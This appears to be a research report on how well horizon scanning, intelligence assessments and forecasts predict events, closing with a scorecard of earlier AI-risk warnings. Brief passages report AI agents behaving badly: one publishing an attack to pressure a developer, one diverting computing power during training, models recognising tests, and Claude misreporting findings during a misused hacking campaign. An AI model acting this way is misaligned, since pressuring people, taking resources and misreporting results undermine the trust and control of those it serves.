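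Probabilities are useful even for events that nobody can predict. From a forecast close to the base rate, a president could at least learn that the analysts did not know, which was not clear from "will witness the transformation of North Korea". If the council had attached a probability to every such claim, readers could by now use a few hundred Brier scores to judge how far to trust its numbers. However, an analyst who made a 15-year forecast in 1997 would have had to wait until 2012 for the result, and would probably have changed jobs by then. Questions about intermediate steps over one or two years would give quicker feedback, and researchers have since used short-range questions to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market.

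The European Union has reviewed some of its own errors. In EUISS's *What we got wrong*, the EU's security institute went through failed predictions, including several from the EU's 2012 report *Global Trends to 2030*, and found six causes:

- status quo bias, or seeing the future as more of the present
- extending one trend in a straight line without allowing for people's reactions
- assuming that a new thing must replace an old one
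- fear and hope
- missing knowledge
- policies that changed in response to the warning

Some of the EU's own mistakes came from optimism. The 2012 report described the spread of human rights as "gradually delegitimising the use of force" and predicted that cyberspace would become an area of free expression. Other statements were too vague to check, such as the claim that people would feel empowered as part of a global human community.

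EUISS deliberately left out events that nobody had predicted, such as Brexit, so its review covers false alarms and failed forecasts but not misses. The review also shows how hard the biases are to escape. Writing before Covid-19, the institute gave fear of pandemics as an example of excessive pessimism and declared that translation would always require a human translator. Its main recommendation, that governments regularly review their own statements and record how accurate they were, is sound.

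### The defence that foresight does not predict

Foresight practitioners often reply that they never meant to predict anything. Gordon told Pavgi that the 2015 edition offered "explorations" of possible change. The chairman of the National Intelligence Council wrote in the foreword to its *Global Trends 2025* (2008) that the report was "not meant to be an exercise in prediction or crystal ball-gazing". *Global Trends 2040* carries a similar disclaimer. The defence fits these later editions better than the first, whose drafters set out to describe what was most likely.

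A government that cannot tell which future is coming can still look for policies that do well in most of them. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's review for the American foreign-policy think tank fp21, describes an example. Analysts compared climate policies across 1,611 plausible futures, which they built by combining different values for 30 uncertain inputs, such as the cost of solar power. A carbon tax helped in all of them, so the analysts could recommend it without a forecast. Subsidies for clean technology were worthwhile except where climate damage was small and the technology spread easily, so the analysts had to estimate probabilities for those two inputs before deciding on subsidies.

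Reviewers can test the claim that a scan gives early warning. The scan must pick out important developments better than chance would, and soon enough for somebody to respond. A claim to explore possible futures cannot fail that test, but it also gives a government no reason to expect that the scan will catch the next dangerous use of AI. Defenders of foresight tend to make both claims. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, the columnist Paul Pillar praises earlier editions of Global Trends for "presciently" identifying global pandemics and increased migration. If those count as hits, the record should also include the misses on North Korea and South Africa.

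Exploration can also be partly tested. Reviewers can check whether any of the scenarios covered what happened, and whether people who took part in an exercise later coped better than similar people who did not. The second test is fairer for a method meant to prepare people.

### Evidence that foresight helps

Researchers have seldom made that comparison. Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles and found strong evidence for trained human forecasting and statistical prediction, but little for foresight, in which he includes horizon scanning. His colleague at fp21 called the result "a yellow light, not a red one", since the main problem is that foresight practitioners have shown little interest in measuring their results.

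A model from a task force set up by the CIA ranked countries by their risk of civil war, coups and similar upheavals. The fifth of countries it ranked riskiest included 86% of the cases of instability from 1995 to 2004, with a specificity of 81%. When researchers applied the same model to 2005–2014, it caught only 35%. Flagging a fifth of countries at random would catch about 20%, so the model had lost most of its value within a decade. Its users could detect the decline because the model gave definite answers, whereas a foresight unit whose judgement had declined as much might never notice.

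Evaluators of foresight more often count publications or ask participants whether they were satisfied than check whether predictions came true. In 2009, an EU horizon scan produced 370 issues, and 270 outside experts rated them for relevance, novelty and probability. They judged that surveillance sensors were likely to spread by 2020 and that a major war was unlikely by then. Evaluators could have compared those judgments with what had happened by 2020. An early assessment instead reported that participants were satisfied and that a European Commission document had cited the scan.

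The most interesting positive result in Scherer's review comes from a study of 70 firms. Researchers compared how much foresight each firm needed in 2008 with how much it practised, then looked at its profitability in 2015. Firms whose effort matched their need had an average profitability of 16%, while those one level below or above their need averaged 10%. If the mismatch caused the lower profitability, a government could spend too much on scanning as well as too little.

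But the researchers did not assign firms to foresight at random, and well-run firms may be better both at judging how much foresight they need and at making money. Seventy firms is also a small sample once it is divided into groups. The study measured profit, so it cannot show whether the more profitable firms foresaw anything. Given these limits, its findings are at most a reason to run a better study.

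Follow-up studies of foresight work in the public sector have found mixed results. According to a review of the US Coast Guard's scenario exercises, some of the planning done in 1998 helped it adapt quickly after the 2001 attacks. Participants in New Zealand's 1997 scenarios for health care said twenty years later that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. After a workshop in Mali on the future of farming, 92% of participants agreed that it had helped them build relationships, but the researchers found no obvious change in policy. Horowitz and Tetlock see some similar value in the process. In a passage quoted in the blog post *analyzing the future* (2012), they argue that producing Global Trends was worthwhile even if it improved knowledge of the future only minimally. Better contacts may help in a crisis, though a government could build them more cheaply than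 by writing a foresight report.

### How warnings get lost

Accuracy alone would not solve the problem, because officials ignore good forecasts too. According to Scherer, scholars who followed up a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence found virtually no evidence that even its most accurate forecasts reached intelligence reports, let alone policymakers.

Reviews of public-sector scanning in Britain, Australia and New Zealand suggest several obstacles to its influence on decisions, which Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues summarise in *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation using a weight of evidence framework* (2016). Scanners often worked to different timetables and priorities from decision-makers. Officials lacked the capacity to engage with uncertainty and keep an open mind about unfamiliar possibilities. Scanning teams seldom evaluated their output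 or showed how to use it.

These obstacles reinforce each other. A weak signal often comes from a blog or a company website, and officials who have to defend their decisions will want stronger evidence. By the time several good studies exist, much of the lead time is gone. Officials who have never seen a team's track record have no reason to trust its early warnings, and the team has little chance to build a track record if nobody listens to it.

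Garnett and colleagues, who supported a scanning partnership led by Britain's environment department, tried to make early evidence easier to trust. They recorded the source, type and date of every item. They then assessed whether each issue was plausible, how much it would matter, and what it implied for policy, and asked experts and officials to help rank what remained. If they judged an issue implausible, they kept it in a database for reconsideration in later scans. These records would help an official trace a warning to its source, but they are less useful for judging how often such warnings are right, which requires a count of past results.

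Timing and ownership may matter more than presentation. If a scanning team warns of a risk after ministers have settled the year's budget, and no department is responsible for that risk, even a vivid and well-sourced report will probably go unread. Warnings about AI are especially likely to be neglected this way because AI risks cut across departments. A warning about AI-assisted fraud could belong to the police, the bank regulator or the ministry for technology, and each can reasonably assume that another is handling it.

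### A closure in Washington and a weekly meeting in Singapore

In August 2025 the United States closed the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that wrote Global Trends. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, scrapped the edition already in draft. According to a *Fact Sheet* from her office, ODNI, the group had neglected its purpose and the draft violated professional standards "to propagate a political agenda" that ran counter to the president's priorities. The closure was part of a reorganisation. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* reports that it would cut the office from nearly 2,000 people that February to about 1,300.

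Former officials gave The New York Times a different explanation, saying that the group's work on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever served a political agenda and warned that the country could be unprepared for threats such as climate change. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* adds that a later administration would struggle to revive the series because staff must begin the months of work on each edition under the previous president.

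Outsiders could not judge the complaint about standards because Gabbard withheld the draft. The complaint about priorities is weak on its face, since a warning can be unwelcome and still correct. Sullivan vouched for the staff's professionalism but did not show that their reports were accurate or useful. After 28 years of Global Trends, neither side could point to a record of its forecasts scored for accuracy.

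The wider council has since shrunk. Gabbard resigned in May 2026, and several of the council's senior staff left in June under an acting director, according to a report cited in Griffin's *Estimating the estimators*. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director in July.

*Honing Our Edge* (Tse, 2026) describes how staff and interns at the Singapore government's Centre for Strategic Futures now spend an hour every Monday discussing odd recent events. They collect these from newsletters, social media, workshops and colleagues in other agencies. One example was an AI agent that published an attack on a software developer to shame him into accepting its changes to a project. The team groups related events into clusters, ranks them with colleagues from outside the centre, and uses them to alert other teams or start research.

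Weekly meetings suit AI better than a report every four years, and having outsiders help rank the clusters may reduce the mismatch in priorities that the British and Australasian reviews found. The centre leaves the search for signals largely to people, because Tse and colleagues think AI tools underrate events that are too recent or too local to appear much in their training data. Tse does not report how many of the team's signals later proved important, though a team that meets every week could start counting them within a year or two.

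## Direct tests of written assessments against numerical forecasts

To score a written assessment, a reviewer must first turn its words into numbers, and people interpret the same words very differently. In one experiment, readers took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%. A few researchers have found a way to measure what vague sentences convey, so they can score prose and numerical forecasts on the same scale.

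### Turning prose into probabilities

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) set out the method in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They copied every unconditional claim about the future from a document, keeping close to its wording. Several readers then wrote down the probability that the document seemed to give each event, regardless of their own views, and the researchers averaged the answers. Other people, who had not seen the document, checked whether each event had happened. Anyone could then score the document as if its authors had given numerical probabilities.

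For instance, a 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate judged that outside countries were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. One reader took this to mean an 80% chance that outsiders would not be a major driver, another took it to mean 85%, and a third declined to give a number. One of the two people checking outcomes decided that outsiders had been a major driver, and the other could not tell. The forecast's error was therefore 0.83, the gap between the readers' average and an outcome of zero. The same document described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Readers put the implied chance that it would do so at 30%, 50% and 70%, a spread so wide that the statement was of little use as a forecast. The checkers also disagreed about whether Turkey had done so.

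Lehner and colleagues applied the method to 14 documents: nine from Stratfor, a private intelligence publisher, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two declassified US estimates. They extracted 237 events and could determine the outcomes of 187. Calibration was good, with an average gap of 11 percentage points between the inferred probabilities and how often the events happened. But the mean absolute error, the average gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.356, compared with 0.50 for assigning a probability of 50% to every event.

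The error was high partly because the authors left out obvious forecasts and mostly described things they expected to happen. As a result, 61% of the inferred probabilities fell between 70% and 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who reported only events with a 75% chance would have an expected error of 0.375. Published scans have the same limitation because they also omit most of what their authors rejected.

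The documents also varied widely in accuracy. Readers of Stratfor's 2011 forecast for Sudan inferred an average probability of 74% for the events that happened and 8% for those that did not. In its forecast for Iran and Iraq that year, the average was higher for events that did not happen (50%) than for those that did (32%).

Many analysts dislike having their forecasts scored. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) list the objections they heard, including that an early warning is more useful than an accurate one and that a policy may prevent the event the analysts forecast. They reply that analysts who are never scored will probably overrate themselves. When political experts in an earlier study recalled their own numerical forecasts, they remembered them as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what had happened than they really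 were. Vague wording makes such errors easier, because an analyst can honestly remember "may occur" as having meant more than 50% if the event happened and less if it did not.

### Intelligence reports and a prediction market

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) used the same method to compare reports with a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. The market ran on a classified network for US intelligence analysts, who traded with points instead of money. Thousands had joined, and several hundred traded regularly.

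The researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Analysts from several agencies, whom colleagues considered among the most expert on the topic, had agreed on each report. The researchers wrote precise questions for 71 of the forecasts. In their fictional example, a passage about possible fighting between two groups became a question about whether clashes would kill at least 100 people within one week before a set date. They kept the wording of the other 28 loose and close to the report's own, and the market's administrators judged the outcomes.

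Five experienced analysts read the reports. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in this order: a personal forecast, the probability the report implied, the probability it implied in light of later news, and an updated personal forecast. The readers had other duties, so no question had all five readers and 16 had only one. Stastny and Lehner compared each answer with the market's price on the same day.

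| Source of the probability | Mean absolute error | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Readers' own first forecasts | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| Reports, as readers understood them | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Reports, read in the light of later news | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own updated forecasts | not published | 0.150 |

On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth than those the readers took from the reports. Traders had newer information, because the questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports appeared. But the market's advantage shrank with the delay, from 0.170 for questions posted within 35 days to 0.017 for those posted after more than 50. If newer information explained the advantage, it should have grown. The market also remained more accurate when readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for later news.

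The published calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Both sides therefore did worse than someone who answered 0% to every question, who would have had a mean absolute error of 0.18, compared with the market's 0.302.

The measure is part of the problem because absolute error rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an error of 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. The Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration, but on that measure the market, with hundreds of analysts, still did about as well as answering 0% every time. The market scored 0.188, and answering 0% would have scored about 0.18. The comparison is approximate because the market's average gives more weight to questions with more readers.

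That rule would never warn anyone, so it helps to treat the forecasts as warnings. If a probability above 60% counts as a flag, the results are:

| | Events flagged, of 18 | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, as readers understood them | 11 | 18 | 61% | 38% |
| Prediction market | 10 | 11 | 56% | 48% |

The reports and the market caught about the same number of events, and a difference of one is meaningless with only 18 events. The market raised fewer false alarms, but a government that cares most about missed risks would have gained little by replacing the reports with the market.

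### Mandel's objections and the reply

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data and calculated the Brier scores in the table. He doubted that readers could give their own forecast and then ignore it a few minutes later when judging what probability a report implied. Their own forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they took from the reports. The reports also looked more accurate when better forecasters read them, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. The best reader's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.145 and the worst reader's 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them.

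Mandel's other finding weakens the original conclusion more. The readers' first forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, practically the same as the market's 0.188, although each reader had worked alone. After reading the reports, they scored 0.150, marginally better than the market. If single analysts can match the market, the wisdom of crowds poorly explains the market's lead over the reports. The market beat the readers' first forecasts on absolute error, but the Brier score is the fairer test because it does not reward exaggerated forecasts.

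Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered the first objection well. If someone guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies a forecast from a weather site, the two sets of numbers will agree closely because summers are hot, even though the guesses did not influence the copying. To allow for this, Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's personal forecasts with the probabilities that other readers took from the same reports. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both sets of numbers came from the same reader. The difference between the squared correlations suggests that readers' own views explain roughly 12% of the variation in what they took from the reports, which is a modest bias.

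They also argued that they meant to measure the reports as readers understood them. An author who writes "fair chance" may have no number in mind, so there may be no correct reading. This defence is reasonable, since a minister reading the report also has only the words. Of the 83 questions answered by two or more readers, 22 had readings that differed by 50 percentage points or more.

Their reply does not address the readers who matched the market on their own, and it still offers crowd wisdom as a likely explanation. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in its abstract, which is that experienced analysts inferred less accurate probabilities from the reports than they already held. It is unknown whether the people who wrote the reports would have been less accurate than the market if asked for numbers. Mandel proposes a test in which some analysts would answer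 a set of questions in approved verbal terms and others in numbers, while the market answered the same questions.

The reports did have some value beyond their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the report's implied forecast, and 32 of these changes brought the reader closer to the truth. One reader, for example, started with an estimate of 60%, understood the report to mean 75%, and then lowered the estimate to 25%. When readers moved towards the report's forecast, 72 changes made their estimates more accurate and 81 made them less accurate. Readers seem to have learned more from the reports' evidence and reasoning than from their conclusions, although 37 cases is a small sample. A horizon scan could likewise be useful for its explanations even if its authors judge likelihood badly.

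### The Canadian record

Canadian analysts have a much better record than the American reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that a government intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The unit's analysts had attached numbers to their judgements, so nobody had to infer probabilities from the wording. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. According to an account in Policy Options, attaching numbers also helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean.

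The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their mean Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes divided the score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Variance is the score someone would get by always forecasting the overall frequency of events. Discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separated the events that happened from those that did not, lowers the score, and calibration error raises it.

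This allows a rough comparison with the American market. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074 against a baseline of 0.240, a reduction of about 70%. The American market scored 0.188, which was worse than its baseline of about 0.149, based on 18 events in 99 questions. Nobody could have known either baseline in advance, but the two results differ greatly.

The Canadian analysts were mainly underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found that calibration improved when they replaced forecasts of 75% with 90%, and forecasts of 90% with certainty. A similar adjustment reduced the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points, although they tuned and tested it on the same forecasts. Analysts were most underconfident on difficult questions and on the ones most important to policy. Officials who knew this could read the unit's warnings as somewhat stronger than they sounded.

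*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) provides evidence against the idea that the Canadian unit succeeded because its questions were easy, as when a war has only a 1 in 10 chance of starting within six months. In a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, the unit's key judgements were as accurate as the rest, and the forecasts made with near certainty separated events from non-events less well than the others did. However, the study compared the unit with guesswork strategies, which are much easier to beat than a rival team or a market working on the same questions.

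Vague wording was a problem in Canada too. Mandel and Barnes could not code 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts (44%) because the wording was too imprecise. The unit still did much better than guesswork when all of these were treated as 50% forecasts. Their 2014 study had left out forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might", and counting those as 50% raised the Brier score only from 0.074 to 0.097. But these scores overstate how much an official gets from a report in which nearly half the forecasts are too vague to code.

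Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about ten years of this research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. The forecasts were accurate whether or not analysts had attached numbers, but much of that accuracy disappeared if users relied on their own interpretations of the verbal terms. This may explain part of the gap between the two countries' results, because the Canadian researchers scored what the writers meant and the American researchers scored what readers understood. A scanning team's good judgement could lose some of its value in the same way, but the team could prevent much of that loss with little effort by writing a number next to each important claim.

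### What forecasting tournaments showed

In a forecasting tournament, organisers give many people the same resolvable questions and score their answers. This makes it clear what each forecaster meant and lets organisers assign people to different conditions to see what improves their forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports on a US tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so the results may not hold for everyone.

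Brief training makes forecasters more accurate. In research that fp21 reviewed, untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and those with an hour of training were 41% more accurate. The training covered probability, especially starting from the base rate of similar cases. Another experiment asked people to think of analogies in a structured way, which raised accuracy from 32% to 46%. Accuracy reached 60% among people who thought of several analogies or had direct experience of one. Participants avoided the technique when they weren't told to use it, because it was hard work.

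Teams usually forecast better than individuals, especially when members take part as equals and discuss their reasons. The benefit can disappear if a senior person dominates, if the most confident member is not the most accurate, or if the group starts from an optimistic figure. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman cite research in which ordinary face-to-face meetings produced less accurate forecasts than a simple average of participants' earlier estimates. Scanning panels hold similar discussions, and their organisers could check whether these help by keeping members' scores from before and after each workshop and later comparing the two.

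The method of combining forecasts matters less than one might expect. In an experiment that assigned people to work alone, in teams or in a prediction market, markets did better at the start of short questions and teams did better on longer ones. The Delphi method, which many scans use in some form, improves accuracy about as much as quicker group methods. That is a weak reason to abandon Delphi, because the research on it is old and inconsistent.

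*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* finds that the confidence of thousands of tournament forecasters, predicting hundreds of events over three years, roughly matched their accuracy, whereas political experts in an earlier long-running study were persistently overconfident.

The tournaments gave people unusually good conditions for learning. Participants in the two-year tournament made 121 forecasts each on average and received scores and leaderboard rankings as questions closed, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. Such feedback requires short questions, and a question that opened and closed within a three-year tournament could not look more than three years ahead. The results therefore provide little evidence about forecasting accuracy over the 15 to 20 years that *Global Trends* tried to cover.

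### Statistical warning of conflict

Governments also use statistical models to warn of war and political collapse. These models rate every country, including the ones that stay peaceful, so researchers can calculate sensitivity and specificity directly.

The CIA task force's model, whose sensitivity fell from 86% to 35% within a decade, used only four inputs: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and discrimination by the state. Its developers fitted it to data from 1955 to 1994 and backtested it on data from 1995 to 2004. Testing a model on data not used to fit it is good practice, and the result looked excellent.

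Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power had varied widely over time and peaked in the years its developers used to test it. The Arab uprisings of 2011 do not fully explain the later decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

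In the model's best decade, a flag multiplied the odds that a country would become unstable by about 4.5. In the next decade the factor fell below 2, assuming the model still flagged a fifth of countries. A model of AI harm could lose its predictive value faster, because AI changes more quickly than governments or infant mortality do, and its developers would have a few years of data instead of four decades. One successful backtest would be weak evidence that the model still worked.

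A forecasting method can also be highly accurate and still give no warning of change. The US Defense Department funded a system called ICEWS to forecast rebellions, international crises and other instability. Its combined models reportedly reached more than 90% accuracy for every type of event. As fp21 points out, for rare events such as rebellion, simply predicting that next year will be the same as this year was also more than 90% accurate. That rule misses every change, such as a peaceful country becoming violent, while the best ICEWS model caught 56% of them.

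*Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* describes a system with a similar weakness. The researchers divided two-year periods in 25 countries into half-months, about 6% of which contained a crisis. Their model was usually more than 90% accurate, but always predicting no crisis would have been about 94% accurate. The researchers judged the model's precision and sensitivity too low for practical use.

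VIEWS, a conflict prediction project, held a competition to forecast monthly changes in the number of deaths from fighting, for countries and for small squares on the map. Every entry beat a forecast of no change and the organisers' benchmark model, and simple models did at least as well as complicated ones. The Early Warning Project at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates the risk of new mass killings. Since 1994, countries where one occurred had an average estimated risk of 8%, compared with 3% elsewhere. An 8% risk is too low to justify most drastic measures, but it can help officials decide which countries to watch.

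Slow data also reduce the lead time of the museum's project. Some 2023 data were not ready until late 2024, when a forecast for 2024 would have been nearly useless. The project therefore forecasts two years at a time, so that users get at least one year of warning.

### Finding the question in the first place

In all these studies, someone had already decided what to forecast. Tournament organisers wrote the questions, and the developers of conflict models chose which kinds of violence to predict. In Stastny and Lehner's comparison, the questions came from the intelligence reports themselves, so the analysts had already identified the issues and the traders only had to estimate probabilities. If an important development appeared in none of the 41 reports, its omission did not lower the accuracy score of either the reports or the market.

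The studies also looked only a short way ahead. Most of the American market's questions stayed open for several months to a year, and the Canadian forecasts reached about a year ahead. For questions already written and due to close soon, the evidence favours numerical forecasts, training and regular scoring, but it gives much less support to any particular way of collecting the forecasts. It also does not offset fp21's finding that the evidence for foresight is weak, because good forecasters may be no better than anyone else at noticing new issues.

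A fair test would have to score the search for issues separately from the forecasts. Organisers could ask a scanning panel and a group of trained forecasters to each write 50 questions about the next two years, then have both groups forecast all 100. After two years, people who had seen neither list would write down the most important developments. The share of these developments covered by a group's questions would estimate its sensitivity, and the Brier scores would show which group judged likelihood better. The organisers would have to agree beforehand what counts as a match between a question and a development.

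## What scans of AI risk foresaw and missed

A cruder check is already possible for AI by comparing published lists of risks with later events. Three groups published such lists between 2018 and 2023 and explained how they made them.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. Its 36 participants included researchers from the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, academics, and specialists in drones and cybersecurity. On the first day they discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and practical, but nobody ranked the threats. The 26 authors then did more research and wrote short scenarios, which they did not intend as definitive forecasts. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, which takes their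 list to early 2023. Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) instead reported that the forecasts covered "the next decade", which is twice as long.

In February 2019, University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop on AI and future crime. Of the 31 delegates, 14 came from universities, ten from the public sector and seven from private firms. The organisers had gathered examples from research, news and fiction, and the delegates added their own. They looked up to 15 years ahead, to 2034. The organisers published the ranking in 2020.

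Six small groups rated about 20 kinds of crime for victim harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. For each of these they placed the crimes on a grid with room for only one crime at either extreme, which forced them to compare crimes with one another. The organisers averaged and rescaled the scores, then combined them:

severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

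Taking the minimum means a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging. A crime that scores 3 for harm and 1 for profit, but −1 for achievability and 0 for difficulty of defeat, scores −1 overall. The ranking shows what worried the delegates most, but it contains no probabilities.

The third list comes from the British Government Office for Science. For its *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, officials consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, including people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and who controls it, and combined them into five scenarios for 2030. They did not rank the scenarios or give probabilities, and they left out benign futures because they wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult ones. According to the office's fuller *AI 2030 Scenarios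 Report*, the experts worked quickly to be ready for a summit that November and may have missed some evidence.

### Scoring the warnings

The verdicts below are this report's judgments, and another reader could reasonably disagree with some of them. A warning "happened" if a documented event matches its method, kind of attacker and kind of victim, where the warning specified them. It "partly happened" if one of these differs or the event occurred only in a test or in training. "Not yet" means no matching event is publicly known, and "too vague" means no event could clearly prove the warning wrong. Timing and scale don't affect the verdicts, because a group can name a risk correctly and still misjudge when it will arrive or how much damage it will do.

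Much of the evidence comes from an FBI notice on AI-assisted fraud, Anthropic's reports on misuse of its Claude models, a paper by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues.

| Warning | Made by | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake videos of state leaders | Brundage and colleagues | Happened | Fake video of Ukraine's president telling troops to surrender, March 2022 |
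| Attackers no longer need to speak the victim's language | Brundage and colleagues | Happened | FBI, December 2024: foreign criminals use AI to translate messages to US victims |
| AI automates much of a hacking operation | Brundage and colleagues | Happened | Anthropic, November 2025: Claude did most of the work in a spying campaign |
| One person attacks with many autonomous drones | Brundage and colleagues | Not yet | No matching attack known |
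| A fake video call from a child persuades an elderly parent to hand over money | UCL workshop | Partly happened | FBI, December 2024: criminals clone relatives' voices and fake video calls from executives |
| AI finds blackmail material on many people and tailors the threats | UCL workshop | Partly happened | Anthropic, August 2025: a criminal used Claude to extort organisations |
| Terrorists use driverless vehicles as weapons | UCL workshop | Not yet | No matching attack known |
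| Open-source AI agents hijack data and computing power | Government Office for Science | Partly happened | Alibaba-linked researchers, December 2025: an agent in training diverted computing power |
| Evaluators cannot tell whether an AI system behaves differently because it recognises a test | Government Office for Science | Happened | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026: models more often tell tests from real use |
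| People see the internet as "increasingly polluted" | Government Office for Science | Too vague | No measure or threshold |

The share of these warnings that came true is not the precision of the lists, because the table leaves out most of their vaguer entries. The lists also differ in what they cover:

| Threat | Brundage and colleagues | UCL workshop | British government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voices and video | Named, for hacking and propaganda | Ranked most worrying of all | Named, for fraud and spying |
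| Sexual deepfakes | One paragraph, after they had appeared | No category of their own | Absent from the scenarios |
| Automated phishing and hacking | Central | Phishing ranked high, hacking medium | Named |
| Attacks by drones or robots | A full chapter | Driverless vehicles ranked high, drones medium | Hardly mentioned |
| AI agents acting on their own | Excluded | Not considered | Central to two scenarios |

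### Fake voices and faces

The first two groups named impersonation before it became a common crime. In March 2019, about a year after Brundage and colleagues published and a month after the UCL workshop, the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to criminals. The firm's insurer said they had used software to imitate the voice of the parent company's chief executive. British officials, by contrast, began their interviews after the US Federal Trade Commission had warned families about cloned voices in March 2023. By June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had listed deepfake fraud among the harms that people already suffer daily.

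The UCL delegates were less accurate about the victims, expecting that criminals after money would find individuals easier to deceive than institutions. Criminals do target individuals, but in early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. A bank or company that relied on the ranking could have concluded that its customers needed protection more than its finance department did.

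Brundage and colleagues expected forged video to weaken the public's trust in recordings of political events. The fake surrender video of 2022 closely matched their warning and appeared within the five years they considered. But it was crude, Ukrainians quickly recognised it as fake, and it did far less damage than Brundage and colleagues had feared.

All three groups did badly on sexual deepfakes. Nobody at the Oxford workshop seems to have raised them in time to be useful. Brundage and colleagues were still writing when Reddit users began posting pornographic videos with swapped faces in late 2017, and they added a paragraph about the videos to their chapter on political security. They had been thinking about politicians, and they treated the videos as an early sign that people might stop believing what they see, without discussing the women whose faces had been used. Women were the technology's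 main victims. In September 2019, the security firm Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic.

The UCL method made this kind of harm easy to overlook. Delegates gave low harm scores to crimes against one person at a time, so AI-assisted stalking ranked near the bottom. But software can make an offence against one person so easy that thousands of people commit it. In January 2026, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that users were making sexual images of women and children with its chatbot, Grok. A panel could avoid this error by separately estimating the harm to each victim and the likely number of offences, then multiplying them.

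The forgery of art and music, the crime the delegates ranked lowest, also deserved more attention. They reasoned that AI could not produce a physical painting good enough to fool an auction house, but a forger can sell digital work instead. In August 2023, the writer Jane Friedman found books on Amazon that someone had published under her name. She believed they were AI-generated.

### Hacking came before robots

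Automated hacking arrived roughly as Brundage and colleagues described it, but later than many specialists expected. In a 2017 survey of attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% thought that attackers would use AI within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues, who cite the survey, still knew of no publicly documented attack using AI in February 2018.

Two of the clearest cases date from 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to set ransom demands based on their financial records. Brundage and colleagues had predicted that criminals would use AI to estimate what victims could and would pay. In November, Anthropic described a campaign by a Chinese state-backed group against about 30 organisations, in which Claude carried out most of the operation. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported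 findings it had not made.

Both cases came more than two years after the five-year period ended. The forecast was not clearly wrong, because the authors considered only a limited range of technology and did not say that criminals would adopt it by then. The delay shows why a warning should give separate dates for when a capability will exist and when it will be used for harm. A security team needs the second date to decide when to spend money.

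Some of the most dramatic hacking scenarios have not come true. For example, no known outbreak matches the scenario in which criminals adopt AI tools for finding software flaws a year or two after large companies do, and infect hundreds of millions of devices with ransomware.

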